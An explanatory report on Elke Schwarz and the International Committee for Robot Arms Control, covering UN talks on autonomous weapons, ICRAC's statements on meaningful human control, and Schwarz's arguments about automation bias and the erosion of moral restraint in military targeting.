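# Elke Schwarz and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control

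## What is ICRAC, and what is Elke Schwarz's place in it?

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) is a non-governmental organisation of roboticists, computer scientists, philosophers, lawyers and campaigners who want international limits on military robots. Four academics founded it in 2009. Its members have since taken part in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision at that moment. Elke Schwarz, Professor of Political Theory at Queen Mary University of London, is one of its three vice-chairs. She writes about how such weapons affect the moral judgement of the people who use them, and in August 2018 she delivered one of ICRAC's statements at the talks in Geneva.

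### Autonomous weapons and the Geneva talks

An autonomous weapon system, once someone has switched it on, selects targets and fires on them without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses much the same wording in *Autonomous weapons systems*. A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition because a person still picks the target and fires. *Human control for human rights* (Acheson, 2018), a report on the 2018 talks for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, found that most states made the same distinction. They disagreed about how much control is enough. According to Acheson, Japan could accept a machine that selects the target as long as a human starts the attack, while other delegations wanted a person in charge of both steps.

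Governments first took up autonomous weapons at the UN in the Human Rights Council in 2013, after a report by Christof Heyns, then the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. The main forum since has been the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. It has 128 member states (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Its restrictions are in separate protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon. Protocol IV bans blinding lasers, and the ICRC cites it as a case where states outlawed a weapon before its use became widespread. A treaty on autonomous weapons could also be a CCW protocol, and in 2022 eleven states, most of them Latin American, submitted a "Draft Protocol VI".

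The detailed work falls to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which the convention's Fifth Review Conference set up in 2016 and which first met in 2017. Despite its name, the group consists mostly of government delegations, and any member state may send one. Seventy-three did so in 2022, according to the attendance list in the group's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022). The proposals that year included a legally binding instrument, a non-binding one, a clarification of how existing law applies, and no new legal measures at all. By 2026 the task was narrower. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*, the mandate for that year's two sessions was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which leaves open whether the instrument would be legally binding.

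The Group, like the convention as a whole, works by consensus, so any member state can block a text by objecting. In August 2018 a majority of states wanted a binding instrument, but the Group recommended only that it continue exploring options. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) blamed the consensus rule. Much the same happened in November 2026 at the Seventh Review Conference, the periodic meeting that can set new mandates. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reported that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributed the result to American and Russian opposition.

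Organisations such as ICRAC have no say in that consensus. They attend as observers and may speak, submit papers and lobby delegates. The Group's chair sometimes consults them separately. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) describes an online meeting in January 2026 at which the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, went through changes to the draft text with observers. ICRAC can mainly offer governments expertise, so it matters who its members are and what they know.

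ICRAC is easily confused with the ICRC, the Red Cross body, which has a long-standing role in the law of war and its own place in the Group's proceedings, apart from the non-governmental organisations. ICRAC is far smaller and has no such status. The two have close ties. In April 2016 Kathleen Lawand, head of the ICRC's arms unit, gave the keynote address at ICRAC's annual meeting in London, and Schwarz has written for the ICRC's law and policy blog.

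### Founding and mission

ICRAC's founders were Noel Sharkey, a specialist in artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield; Jürgen Altmann, a physicist at the Technical University of Dortmund; and two philosophers, Peter Asaro of The New School in New York and Robert Sparrow of Monash University in Australia. When they started, no UN body had yet debated autonomous weapons. ICRAC's mission statement still calls on the international community to "urgently commence a discussion" about arms control for military robots, although states have now held such discussions for more than a decade.

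ICRAC's published statement proposes five topics for that discussion. The first is the concern that unmanned systems could lower the threshold of armed conflict. The usual reasoning is that a government that risks fewer of its own soldiers will find it easier to start a conflict. This would apply to remotely operated machines as much as to autonomous ones.

ICRAC then calls for a prohibition on the development, deployment and use of armed autonomous unmanned systems, which is its best-known demand. Under this ban, a state could not lawfully build such weapons and keep them in reserve. The moral ground given in the statement is that "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people".

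For weapons with a "man in the loop", the statement's term for a human operator who decides whether to fire, ICRAC asks for limits rather than a ban. The limits would apply to the range of these systems, the weapons they carry, and their deployment in postures that threaten other states. An armed drone under human control can still alarm a neighbouring country if it is based within range of that country's capital.

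In its last two points, ICRAC calls for a ban on arming unmanned systems with nuclear weapons, whether or not a person steers them, and a ban on developing, deploying or using robot weapons in space.

This programme is wider than the one states have been discussing in Geneva. The GGE's mandate covers lethal autonomous weapons systems, which is the second of ICRAC's five points. The talks take place under a convention on conventional weapons, which excludes nuclear arms, and remotely piloted drones don't meet the usual definition of autonomy. Even if the current talks succeeded completely, they would not address a good part of ICRAC's founding agenda.

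### The officers, and how Schwarz became one

In 2026 Asaro chairs ICRAC and Sharkey is emeritus chair. The vice-chairs are Altmann, Schwarz and Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University. Laura Nolan is responsible for IT and Rune Saugmann Andersen of the University of Tampere for membership. Some online accounts still name Sharkey as chair, a post he held when he addressed the GGE in April 2018. ICRAC listed Asaro as vice-chair on a statement he delivered in Geneva in August 2019, so he became chair after that.

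An older, undated ICRAC members list names Sharkey as chair and Altmann, Asaro and the political scientist Denise Garcia as vice-chairs. Schwarz, Suchman, Nolan and Saugmann Andersen are listed as ordinary members. All four have since moved into office, so Schwarz's promotion looks like part of a general change of officers.

When it happened is harder to say, because ICRAC publishes no date for her joining or for her appointment. The earliest fixed point is August 2018, when she spoke on the committee's behalf. Later biographies help a little:

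| Biography | Approximate date | Her position in ICRAC |
|---|---|---|
| CAPAS, a research centre in Heidelberg | 2022/23 fellowship | member |
| Ingeniøren's *Elke Schwarz*, for a Danish conference | 2024 | member |
| ICRC's *Elke Schwarz*, on the ICRC's blog | lists a post of December 2024 | member |
| Queen Mary University of London's *Professor Elke Schwarz* | publications to mid-2025 | vice-chair |
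| Tech Policy Press' *Elke Schwarz* | mentions a 2026/27 fellowship | vice-chair |

The table loosely suggests that she became vice-chair around 2024 or 2025. The date is uncertain because a vice-chair is also a member, biographies may be out of date, and a university may correct a job title without updating the list of publications below it. It is safe to say that she was vice-chair by 2026.

She came to the subject through politics rather than engineering. She took a business degree at Belmont University in the United States, a master's in conflict studies at King's College London and a doctorate at the London School of Economics. Before Queen Mary she taught at University College London, Anglia Ruskin and Leicester. At Queen Mary she rose from lecturer to reader and then professor, and she teaches a course called "Technology, Politics, War".

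Manchester University Press published Schwarz's book *Death Machines: The Ethics of Violent Technologies* in 2018, the year she gave her statement for ICRAC in Geneva. From October 2017 to September 2019, she also held a research grant to study moral agency and meaningful human control over autonomous weapons, the same question she addressed in that statement. Meaningful human control, a standard much discussed at the GGE, requires people to understand a use of force, decide on it and be able to stop it, not just formally approve it.

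Schwarz is a political theorist on a committee that roboticists helped to found. While an engineer can ask whether a machine will tell a soldier from a farmer, she tends to ask what happens to the soldier who relies on the machine. The titles of her articles suggest her answer. One from 2021 refers to "the De-Skilled Moral Agent", and another from 2023 to "the erosion of moral restraint". Since 2024 she has also written on venture capital in the arms industry and on apocalyptic talk about artificial intelligence. One of her co-authors, Neil Renic of the University of Copenhagen, is also a member of ICRAC.

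Sharkey's authority, by contrast, is scientific. Addressing the GGE in April 2018, he introduced himself as chair of an academic organisation and as a member of the scientific community in AI and robotics, with a speciality in machine learning (ICRAC, 2018). With that background, he can reply on technical grounds when a delegate suggests that software will one day comply with the law of war.

Asaro's field, the philosophy of technology, is closer to Schwarz's than to Sharkey's. He has also organised among people who build the technology, helping to coordinate a letter from 1,200 academics in support of Google employees who wanted the company to drop Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for artificial intelligence. Acheson heard him speak about it at a side event during the August 2018 session, where he told delegates that the private sector itself was asking states to act.

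### ICRAC inside Stop Killer Robots

ICRAC is a co-founding member of Stop Killer Robots, the coalition of non-governmental organisations that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons. ICRAC is about three years older than the coalition, which formed in October 2012 and launched publicly in 2013, according to Stop Killer Robots' *About Us*. In the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), its coordinator Mary Wareham put the coalition's membership at 76 organisations, and it now has more than 300.

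ICRAC also shares people with other organisations in the campaign. Its members include Richard Moyes of Article 36 and Wim Zwijnenburg of PAX, and both organisations took part in the campaign's 2018 delegation in their own right.

Official records sometimes list ICRAC as part of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and sometimes by itself. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts (2018) listed the campaign and ICRAC as separate speakers in the general exchange of views. The Group's 2022 report puts ICRAC in brackets after the campaign, as one of twelve organisations in the campaign's delegation. Both listings are possible because ICRAC's people can travel and register with the campaign and still ask to speak under ICRAC's own name.

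On 29 August 2018, for example, the campaign, Human Rights Watch and ICRAC each spoke under its own name, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018). Wareham, who worked for Human Rights Watch, told the meeting that she was speaking as the campaign's coordinator. The campaign and Human Rights Watch still spoke separately in January 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), its representative agreed with what Stop Killer Robots had said, then added points from her own organisation.

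A speech by the coalition's coordinator is therefore not a statement by ICRAC, even if ICRAC agrees with all of it. In August 2018, Schwarz read out a statement on human control of weapons. It gave the committee's position, and ICRAC (2018) published it as such, naming her as the person who delivered it. Her books and articles, however, represent only her own views.

Her own tie to the coalition is formal. ICRAC's current members list gives her title as vice-chair and "Stop Killer Robot Campaign Liaison"; Asaro and the lawyer Thompson Chengeta are also campaign liaisons. Queen Mary's profile lists the campaign among the organisations she has worked with, along with PAX, Drone Wars UK, Airwars and the ICRC, but does not describe the work. She was not in the coalition's delegation to Geneva in April 2018. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaign Delegation* (2018) lists seven people from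 ICRAC, including Sharkey, Asaro and Chengeta. Schwarz spoke for the committee at the Group's next session, four months later.

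## What has ICRAC told governments at the UN, and who spoke for it?

Since 2017 ICRAC has addressed governments in two UN settings. In Geneva its members speak at CCW meetings, mostly sessions of the GGE. In New York the General Assembly runs a separate process in which the Secretary-General collects written views and states hold informal consultations. ICRAC has asked for much the same thing in both: binding rules that keep the selection and attack of targets under human control. Its view of what that control requires has changed more, and by 2025 it also objected to software that only recommends targets to people.

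### The 2017 memorandum

ICRAC wrote a question-and-answer memorandum for delegates to the GGE's first meeting, on 13–17 November 2017. Sharkey, then the chair, spoke for the committee on 15 November, according to the statements archive on ICRAC's website.

The memorandum's longest answer is about precision. ICRAC conceded that an autonomous weapon with good sensors might be more accurate than current weapons, but an accurate weapon can still strike an unlawful target. International humanitarian law requires commanders to spare civilians where they can, to call off an attack if the expected civilian losses exceed the military advantage, and to use all the information available to them. A weapon with good sensors supplies more information, so a commander may not treat it like an unguided bomb. ICRAC concluded that the law demands more human control as better technology makes that control more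 feasible.

This argument shows that someone or something must use the extra information, but not that it must be a person. To argue that it must be a person, ICRAC relied on the further claim that machines would be unable to tell combatants from civilians "for the foreseeable future". It also wrote that AI techniques had not improved much since the 1980s, which already looked doubtful in 2018 and looks wrong now.

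Other arguments in the memorandum depend less on the state of the technology. ICRAC argued that leaving a decision to kill to a machine denies the victim's dignity, relieves soldiers of a moral burden they ought to feel, and removes the chance that compassion will stop someone from killing. It also warned of accidental escalation. If two hostile swarms face each other at close range, their software has a split second to respond to signs of attack. One swarm might mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and fire, and the other would fire back before a person could intervene. Neither side could test for this beforehand, because neither has access to the other's software.

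ICRAC asked states to restrict the use of autonomy in selecting and attacking targets, not to ban any particular technology. Its model was the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which did not restrict other uses of lasers, such as in CD players and laser pointers.

### Sharkey's five levels of human control

At the GGE's April 2018 session, ICRAC concentrated on what human control means. On 9 April, Chengeta told delegates that human control and a ban on fully autonomous weapons were "two sides of the same coin" (ICRAC, 2018). Two days later, according to the text ICRAC posted, Sharkey made the same point, saying that nobody can speak of meaningful human control of an autonomous weapon because a weapon under such control is no longer autonomous.

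How much control is enough is a harder question. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, answered it with a scale that he adapted from research on how people supervise automated machinery. It runs from most human control to least:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack. Sharkey calls this the ideal. The commander knows the situation in the target area at the time, can weigh the likely harm, and can stop the attack quickly.
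2. Software provides a list of targets and a person chooses among them. This could be acceptable if the person has the time and attention to judge each one. A ranked list is riskier, because people tend to take whatever is at the top.
3. Software selects one target and a person must approve it before the attack. Sharkey rejects this. People come to trust the computer's answer and stop looking for evidence against it.
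4. Software selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto it. Sharkey rejects this too, since the attack goes ahead unless someone acts.
5. Software selects the target and attacks without human involvement.

Sharkey's standard is stricter than a ban on autonomous weapons as states usually define them. A level 3 weapon can't fire until a person approves, but he thinks that approval is a weak safeguard.

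His reasons come from psychology. People reason either quickly and automatically, as when riding a bicycle, or slowly and deliberately, as when weighing a diplomatic decision. Slow reasoning takes attention, and stress or hurry easily disrupts it. When people reason quickly, they suppress doubt, invent a story to connect the information in front of them, favour any suggestion already made, and overlook missing evidence. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a suggestion because a computer made it.

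One of Sharkey's examples shows how a short veto period makes this worse. Suppose a man is firing a rifle at a wolf that is hunting his goats, and a drone's software marks him as hostile. The drone will fire in ten seconds unless its operator presses a button. The operator sees a man shooting, which fits the label, and assumes that he is shooting at soldiers. To discover the mistake, the operator would have to doubt the label, widen the camera's view and think again, which might take a minute, and the drone will have fired long before then.

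Experience with the system could make the operator even less likely to intervene. If the software is right in 95 cases out of 100, an operator who never uses the veto will also be right 95 times, and will learn not to use it. The veto is meant for the other five cases, but the operator has neither the time to check them nor the habit of checking.

Sharkey's real-world example is the US Army's Patriot missile system, which shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the Iraq war, killing three airmen. He attributes the errors to the need to veto attacks quickly. This example alone can't establish how much of the fault lay with the short time limit and how much with the system's mistaking friendly aircraft for threats. For level 3, he cites an experiment by M. L. Cummings, who tested an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. Cummings found that operators who approved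 the computer's choices became significantly less accurate when those choices were wrong.

On 12 April Sharkey presented the scale at a side event of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Digital Watch's *Meaningful human control of weapons systems* (2018) summarised him as saying that a person offered several targets will certainly choose one. In his paper he was more cautious, and allowed that an operator might decide that none of the suggested targets is permissible. Another speaker, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, noted that machines had become good at recognising objects, which technical experts had not expected in 2014.

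### August 2018: Sharkey's general statement and Schwarz's on control

ICRAC gave two statements at the GGE's next session. Sharkey delivered the general one, which said that no one could guarantee that autonomous weapons would comply with the law, that machines cannot recognise a human being as a human being, and that such weapons would make conflict more likely (ICRAC, 2018). He called reliance on future technical fixes "hopeware". He then departed from his script, accused some participants of stalling while they developed the weapons, and asked the rest to move ahead with a ban.

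Schwarz's statement, published by ICRAC on 29 August, was about how to secure human control. She distinguished control in use, meaning what the operator must do in each attack, from control by design, meaning that engineers should build weapons that cannot operate without meaningful human control. She then gave three conditions for every attack:

- The commander has full awareness of the target area and can react to changes since the planning stage.
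- The commander takes an active mental part in the attack, with enough time to deliberate on the target and the likely harm.
- Someone can quickly suspend or abort the attack.

Levels 3, 4 and 5 of Sharkey's scale would fail the second condition, at least on his account of how people behave. Schwarz also warned states not to count a legal review of a weapon, or good design, as human control in itself. A review happens before anyone knows who will be in front of the weapon.

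Most of this text was not new, because Sharkey had read out the same three conditions in April in almost the same words. They condense five conditions that he lists at the end of his guidelines. The opening remarks on definitions and the closing warning about reviews are not in his April statement, but that doesn't prove Schwarz wrote them. Schwarz was less confident than the committee. On the day ICRAC posted the statement, the blog of the ICRC (2018) published an article in which she doubted that people could achieve this kind of control in practice.

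In November 2018 Roser Martínez Quirante spoke for ICRAC, in Spanish, at the annual meeting of the CCW's member states.

### 2019: Asaro's statements and a proposal for treaty rules

Asaro repeated the three conditions at the GGE on 26 March 2019 and made a new suggestion, that a treaty could state general principles of control and leave out the design of interfaces. Some states had submitted papers on the many stages of military planning at which people exercise control. ICRAC (2019) welcomed the detail but did not want it to become "a smoke screen" for the main issue, which is whether a person assesses each target.

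On 19 August he spoke again, at informal consultations on a draft by the GGE's chair. ICRAC (2019) had three complaints. The draft aimed at a "normative framework" of unstated legal status, while ICRAC wanted a legally binding instrument. The draft also treated the Group's guiding principles as an outcome, though states had adopted them only to guide discussion. And it did not mention human control. To help fill that gap, Asaro offered delegates a new ICRAC working paper by its members Daniele Amoroso, a lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher.

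Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, argue that no single formula suits every weapon. They consider the Dutch approach too permissive because it accepts human control at the planning stage as sufficient and lets the weapon choose its own targets after launch. But a rule requiring close control of every weapon would also restrict the anti-rocket defences that some states already operate and won't give up. They therefore propose strict control by default, with negotiated exceptions.

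By default, a person would choose the targets, as at levels 1 and 2 of Sharkey's scale. States could agree on exceptions as "if-then" rules. The "if" part covers the weapon's mission, where it operates and how it works, and the "then" part sets the minimum level of control. Human approval of a machine's choice (level 3) might be enough for a fixed military target that people have already identified and mapped, or for targets of opportunity if a person has confirmed that there are no civilians or civilian objects in the area. Supervision with the power to override (level 4) might be enough for systems that defend occupied sites or vehicles, such as Israel's Iron Dome or the American Phalanx. Weapons that loiter, swarm or rely on machine learning are harder to predict, which would favour stricter control. Full autonomy (level 5) would never be acceptable.

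The exceptions depart from Sharkey, who had rejected levels 3 and 4 altogether. Amoroso and Tamburrini also reworded level 4 so that the human supervisor can still override the machine but has no stated time limit. The supervisor would have little time to stop an attack on an incoming rocket under either wording. Patriot batteries also defend occupied sites, so the exception as worded seems to cover the system Sharkey used as his warning. A rule about location could exclude airspace with friendly aircraft in it, but states would have to negotiate that.

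Amoroso and Tamburrini propose that the treaty set out a general duty of human control over all weapon systems, followed by sections on training, design and use. Operators would have to learn the limits of automated targeting. Designers would have to give operators understandable information about what the machine is processing and the reasons for its recommendations. The treaty would also require transparency and verification.

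### Written submissions in 2024 and 2025

ICRAC's website has few UN statements from the years between 2019 and 2024. In resolution 78/241, the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect views on autonomous weapons, including from civil society, which gave ICRAC a new opportunity to contribute. ICRAC posted its submission, with its perspectives and recommendations, on 20 May 2024. The United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), the Secretary-General's report, includes the text in an annex, where Stop Killer Robots has a separate entry. The summary in the main report draws only on states' submissions, so delegates who read only that part would not have seen ICRAC's views.

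A second ICRAC submission, *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General* (11 April 2025), answered a request for views on military AI in general. It is mainly about software that identifies people and objects as possible targets. A person may still decide whether to attack, so these systems need not be autonomous weapons, but ICRAC's concern is that the decision may involve little real judgement. The software relies on vague categories, such as "affiliate" of an armed group, and on records of past behaviour that may not fit a changing situation, so it can mark people as threats by statistical association when no one has seen them do anything threatening. It also produces targets faster than people can check them. ICRAC argued that at sufficient speed, human judgement becomes impossible or meaningless. This extends Sharkey's worry about short veto times to systems that set no time limit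 for a veto.

ICRAC cited research by Human Rights Watch, which reported that the targeting tools in Israel's Gaza operations depend on systematic surveillance of all Palestinian residents. ICRAC concluded that states must not use AI in targeting where doing so violates international law. Such criticism of a named state would be riskier in Geneva. At the GGE's August 2026 session, Russia accepted the rules of procedure on the understanding that non-governmental participants would make no accusations against member states, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

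The 2025 submission names no authors. It cites a post Schwarz wrote for the ICRC's blog in December 2024, along with work by Chengeta and several others. ICRAC evidently drew on her work, but neither the citation nor her position as an officer shows that she drafted the text.

### New York, May 2025

The General Assembly held informal consultations on autonomous weapons in New York on 12–13 May 2025. Asaro gave two statements for ICRAC on the second day. In the one on technology, ICRAC said that methods for verifying AI systems did not yet exist, and that each substantial update could break something that had worked before. It added that generative AI produces false output that is hard to tell from accurate output. Asaro asked for "clear legally binding limitations", arguing that without them nothing would stop states from putting speed and scale first.

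In his statement on ethics, Asaro went further into which targets a machine might attack. Following a two-tier approach proposed by the ICRC, he accepted regulated weapons that autonomously target things that are military by nature, such as tanks and military installations, if people can safely supervise them. He ruled out automated attacks on civilian objects, even when an army is using them and attacking them would be lawful. He argued that deciding how much civilian harm a target is worth is a moral judgement, and that any number a programmer assigns to it is arbitrary. He also ruled out automated attacks on people.

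This demand is narrower than the ban in ICRAC's founding statement, which covers all armed autonomous unmanned systems, and closer to the exceptions of Amoroso and Tamburrini. It also depends on a difference between attacking a tank and attacking a soldier on foot, although the tank's crew may die too. Asaro answered that force in war should aim to remove a threat, and that a machine built to target people makes killing them the goal. He acknowledged that the distinction might sound minor. A critic could reply that a rifleman is also a threat, and that nobody makes a moral judgement about the individual tank crew either.

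Bolton spoke in the session on security. He introduced himself as co-director of Pace University's International Disarmament Institute and a member of ICRAC, and presented a report by the institute. ICRAC published his remarks among its statements, but unlike Asaro, he did not say he was speaking on the committee's behalf. He asked how to ensure that injured civilians receive medical care and those responsible are prosecuted, and who would have to deal with the pollution if an autonomous weapon sank a ship. Recent treaties on other weapons include duties to help victims and restore contaminated land. Bolton wanted states to consider similar duties for autonomous weapons, and said the GGE had not yet discussed them.

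### Schwarz and the record for 2026

ICRAC credits Schwarz with only one of the UN statements it has posted since April 2016, that of August 2018. In August 2026, nothing on its website's front page was newer than the New York statements of May 2025. The site therefore documents no intervention by Schwarz or anyone else from ICRAC at the GGE's March 2026 session. The GGE's last session and the Review Conference had not yet taken place at that time.

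Someone may still have spoken for ICRAC, because the GGE's chair told delegates on 31 August 2026 that the meeting's webpage would carry only the statements that speakers had submitted to the secretariat. He had also consulted observers informally on 24 June. Two speakers on 4 March 2026 represented the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots coalition, not ICRAC. Lauren Barnard spoke on legal reviews of weapons, and Jennifer Menninger spoke on accountability, in a statement given in Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026).

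## What does Schwarz argue, and does it support a treaty?

Schwarz makes two main arguments about autonomous weapons. One is that people lose meaningful control over a weapon when software sets the pace and terms of their decisions, even if they still approve each attack. The other is that processing people as data makes killing systematic, which weakens the restraint of those who do it. Both arguments fit a ban on autonomous weapons better than a rule that only requires some human involvement. In the texts discussed here, dated 2018 to February 2026, she never says outright that states should adopt a binding treaty.

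### Losing control with a human in the loop

Schwarz set out the first argument on the ICRC's blog on 29 August 2018, in *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*. She begins by arguing that a technology is more than a tool for ends people already have. A landline and a smartphone both make calls, but the smartphone has also changed what people pay attention to and what they expect of each other. She thinks targeting software could similarly change how soldiers reason about force.

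The software first changes how the target appears to the operator. It can use only what it receives as data. It may label a chair or a cat reliably, but whether someone is a friend or an enemy depends on relationships and circumstances that are hard to record. The operator therefore sees a person the software has already classified, without the information it couldn't classify.

The software also narrows the options by recommending a course of action, which operators tend to accept for the psychological reasons Sharkey had given the GGE that April. To challenge a recommendation, an operator would need to know how the software arrived at it, and sometimes even the engineers can't tell. Schwarz compares this to the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms took 600 points off the Dow Jones index within minutes. She notes that it took years to explain the crash.

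Speed is the main attraction of autonomous weapons. Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles, detects, evaluates and responds to threats within seconds. Software that predicts threats adds to the pressure to act quickly, because waiting looks dangerous once it has forecast one. Schwarz suspects that this could affect how governments interpret "necessity" and "imminence" when they justify lethal force.

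An operator has little room for moral judgement if they see only the software's categories, can't question its reasoning and have a few seconds to act. They might still be legally responsible. Schwarz therefore separates the legal concept of human control from moral agency. States could agree on a definition of control that settles who is accountable, but the operator might still not have made a real moral decision. She writes that she is "doubtful" that people can keep enough control to make morally meaningful decisions.

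Schwarz's claim is about a tendency, as the brackets in her title suggest. She allows that training and experience might overcome automatic reasoning, but doubts that operators can understand an AI system well enough to notice when it is failing. AI has become far better at interpreting images and context since 2018, which weakens her point about data. Her point about speed has become stronger, because people find it harder to keep up with faster machines.

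In a 2025 article, Schwarz and her co-author Neil Renic quoted a Bloomberg report that a person using Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting programme, could authorise as many as 80 targets in an hour. That is an average of 45 seconds per target, but the figure doesn't show how many approvals were wrong or how much checking other people had done beforehand.

Schwarz (2024), in *The (im)possibility of responsible military AI governance*, a second post for the ICRC's blog, turned from the operator to the institutions that oversee such systems. She sees three obstacles:

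- **Constant updates.** Drone systems reportedly need updating every six to 12 weeks, and AI systems probably more often. Each substantial update can break something, so earlier tests no longer settle whether the system is safe. Regulators also learn which limits a system needs only after it is in use.
- **Investors' interests.** Venture capital firms have put some $130 billion into military technology startups since 2021. Nearly 90% of startups fail, so investors need very large returns from the rest. They lobby for quick contracts and a more permissive attitude to risk.
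- **Expansion.** Once an army has software that finds targets, the question shifts from whether to use it to how to use it more widely. Schwarz expects a move from recognising known targets to "discovering" new suspects.

The point about updates bears most directly on a treaty, because a weapon might change after an inspector certifies it and before anyone fires it. ICRAC made the same point to governments in New York five months later. The point about investors instead helps explain why governments might resist rules, but arms manufacturers lobbied long before AI, and lobbying does not make control impossible.

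### Systematic killing

In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz (2023) set out the second argument. They accept that all armies and the laws of war are systematic to some degree, but they object to "intensified systematization", in which calculation, classification and optimisation for killing matter most. They think autonomous weapons always involve this.

Their account of what happens to the people involved draws on Herbert Kelman, a psychologist who asked in 1973 what weakens ordinary inhibitions against violence. Kelman identified three processes, and Renic and Schwarz find a version of each in autonomous weapons. *Authorization* means that people stop judging an act for themselves once an authority has approved it. With an autonomous weapon, the machine's apparent superiority acts as the authority, and a general may find it as hard to challenge as a private does. *Routinization*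 divides killing into small tasks. One person programs the software, another sets its parameters, a third watches a screen, and each concentrates on doing the task well. *Dehumanization* turns the target into an object, and Kelman thought it also damages the perpetrator, who stops acting as a person with values of his own.

The article's historical examples include colonial wars and the Nazi camps. Renic and Schwarz say that autonomous weapons are not morally equivalent to genocide, and their more useful comparisons are with American wars. In Vietnam, the US military measured success by counting enemy dead, which gave soldiers a reason to count almost anyone as an enemy. In the later drone programme, officials first justified strikes as aimed at confirmed terrorists "at the highest level", but the standard slipped as strikes became routine. An intelligence source said analysts came to call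 the person they were tracking a "selector" instead of using a name. Barack Obama later said the machinery had started to become too easy to use.

The drone programme is the closest of these precedents because its targets were chosen partly from data, but it is imperfect evidence about autonomy because people flew the aircraft and fired the missiles. Renic and Schwarz also acknowledge in a note that the dehumanization occurred mainly at the level of policy, and that many accounts of drone strikes describe intimacy and psychological strain. So distance and data did not make every operator indifferent. An autonomous weapon might remove that strain. Massimiliano Cappuccio and colleagues, whom the article cites, think this would spare soldiers moral injury, while Renic and Schwarz think it would remove a reason to hesitate.

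Their argument about dignity concerns only how the target is chosen. A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one could fire the same missile and cause the same wounds, but in their view the autonomous attack is worse because the machine selects a person by statistical pattern and cannot weigh whether that person is morally liable to attack. Later in December 2023, in *Inhuman-in-the-loop*, Renic and Schwarz turned to Israel's use of AI for targeting in Gaza, where the problem was software working alongside people.

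### Would machines fight more lawfully than soldiers?

The main ethical argument for autonomous weapons starts from how badly people behave in war. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a robot could be programmed never to break the laws of war. Paul Scharre, quoted in Article 36's *War criminality* (2022), summarizes the case by saying that such a machine would not seek revenge or become angry or scared, and could stop killing the instant doing so was no longer lawful.

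Human error strengthens the argument. Renic and Schwarz themselves cite a study by Larry Lewis that attributed close to half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan to people misidentifying targets. A machine that identified targets more accurately might have prevented some of those casualties.

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller developed the case further in 2023. He listed biases that distort human judgement, such as overconfidence, stereotyping and confirmation bias, and found little evidence that training removes them. He concluded that for compliance with the law, "humans are the problem, not the solution." He also argued that people who object to machine killing on principle would have to prohibit autonomous weapons even if the weapons led to fewer civilian deaths and less suffering.

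Schwarz and Renic (2025) reply to Heller in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*. They agree that soldiers are flawed and that having a person merely supervise a machine is not a solution. But they accuse Heller of comparing real soldiers with an ideal machine. Some of his evidence for machine perception was company material, including a promotional video for a scanner that detects concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls and hotels. The company claimed nearly 95% certainty, but that figure is weak evidence of performance on a battlefield, where there is smoke, camouflage and opponents trying to deceive the sensors.

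Schwarz and Renic also reject Heller's view that a weapon simply carries out its programmer's rules. Heller had pointed out that soldiers already fire at places without knowing who is there, a practice called reconnaissance by fire. They answer that such a soldier still understands what it means to kill someone and can take responsibility for it. When a machine selects the target, nobody makes the decision to kill at the time.

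Another reply concerns how often armies use force. Schwarz told Computer Weekly, in *AI interview*, that drones may allow a slightly more precise strike, but civilians will still suffer if governments become more inclined to order strikes. If a new weapon halved the civilian deaths in each attack but an army attacked three times as often, total civilian deaths would rise by half. Arkin's argument is about conduct within an attack, so it could be right about every attack and the war could still kill more civilians.

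Nobody has shown, however, that autonomous weapons would have this effect. The comparison between machines and soldiers is also unsettled. Schwarz and Renic call the belief that machines will morally outperform humans "an article of faith", but their own expectation of less humane war is also a prediction. They concede that better data and hardware may solve some of the technical problems. If that happens, their case will rest more heavily on principle, and they don't fully answer Heller's question about whether they would still object to a weapon that reliably saved civilians. They reply that such benefits are hard to measure and that technical effectiveness is the wrong standard for judging war. Someone who thinks that saving civilians matters most will want a more direct answer. Heller (2025) responded in a rejoinder, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*.

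Sharkey and Asaro would answer Arkin differently. Sharkey's objection is technical. In 2013, he and Lucy Suchman argued that autonomous weapons cannot distinguish civilians from combatants or judge whether harm is proportionate. Better technology could in principle overcome this. Asaro argues from human rights that a person whom an army may kill is owed a human judgement about whether to do so, however accurate the machine is. Schwarz shares much of both positions, and took her account of automatic reasoning from Sharkey, but she gives more attention to the person doing the killing. Suppose an operator approves 80 targets in an hour and every one turns out to be lawful. Sharkey's objection about errors would be much weaker. Asaro could still object that nobody properly considered the 80 people's cases. Schwarz could add that the operator is learning to kill without thinking about it.

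### Ban or permission?

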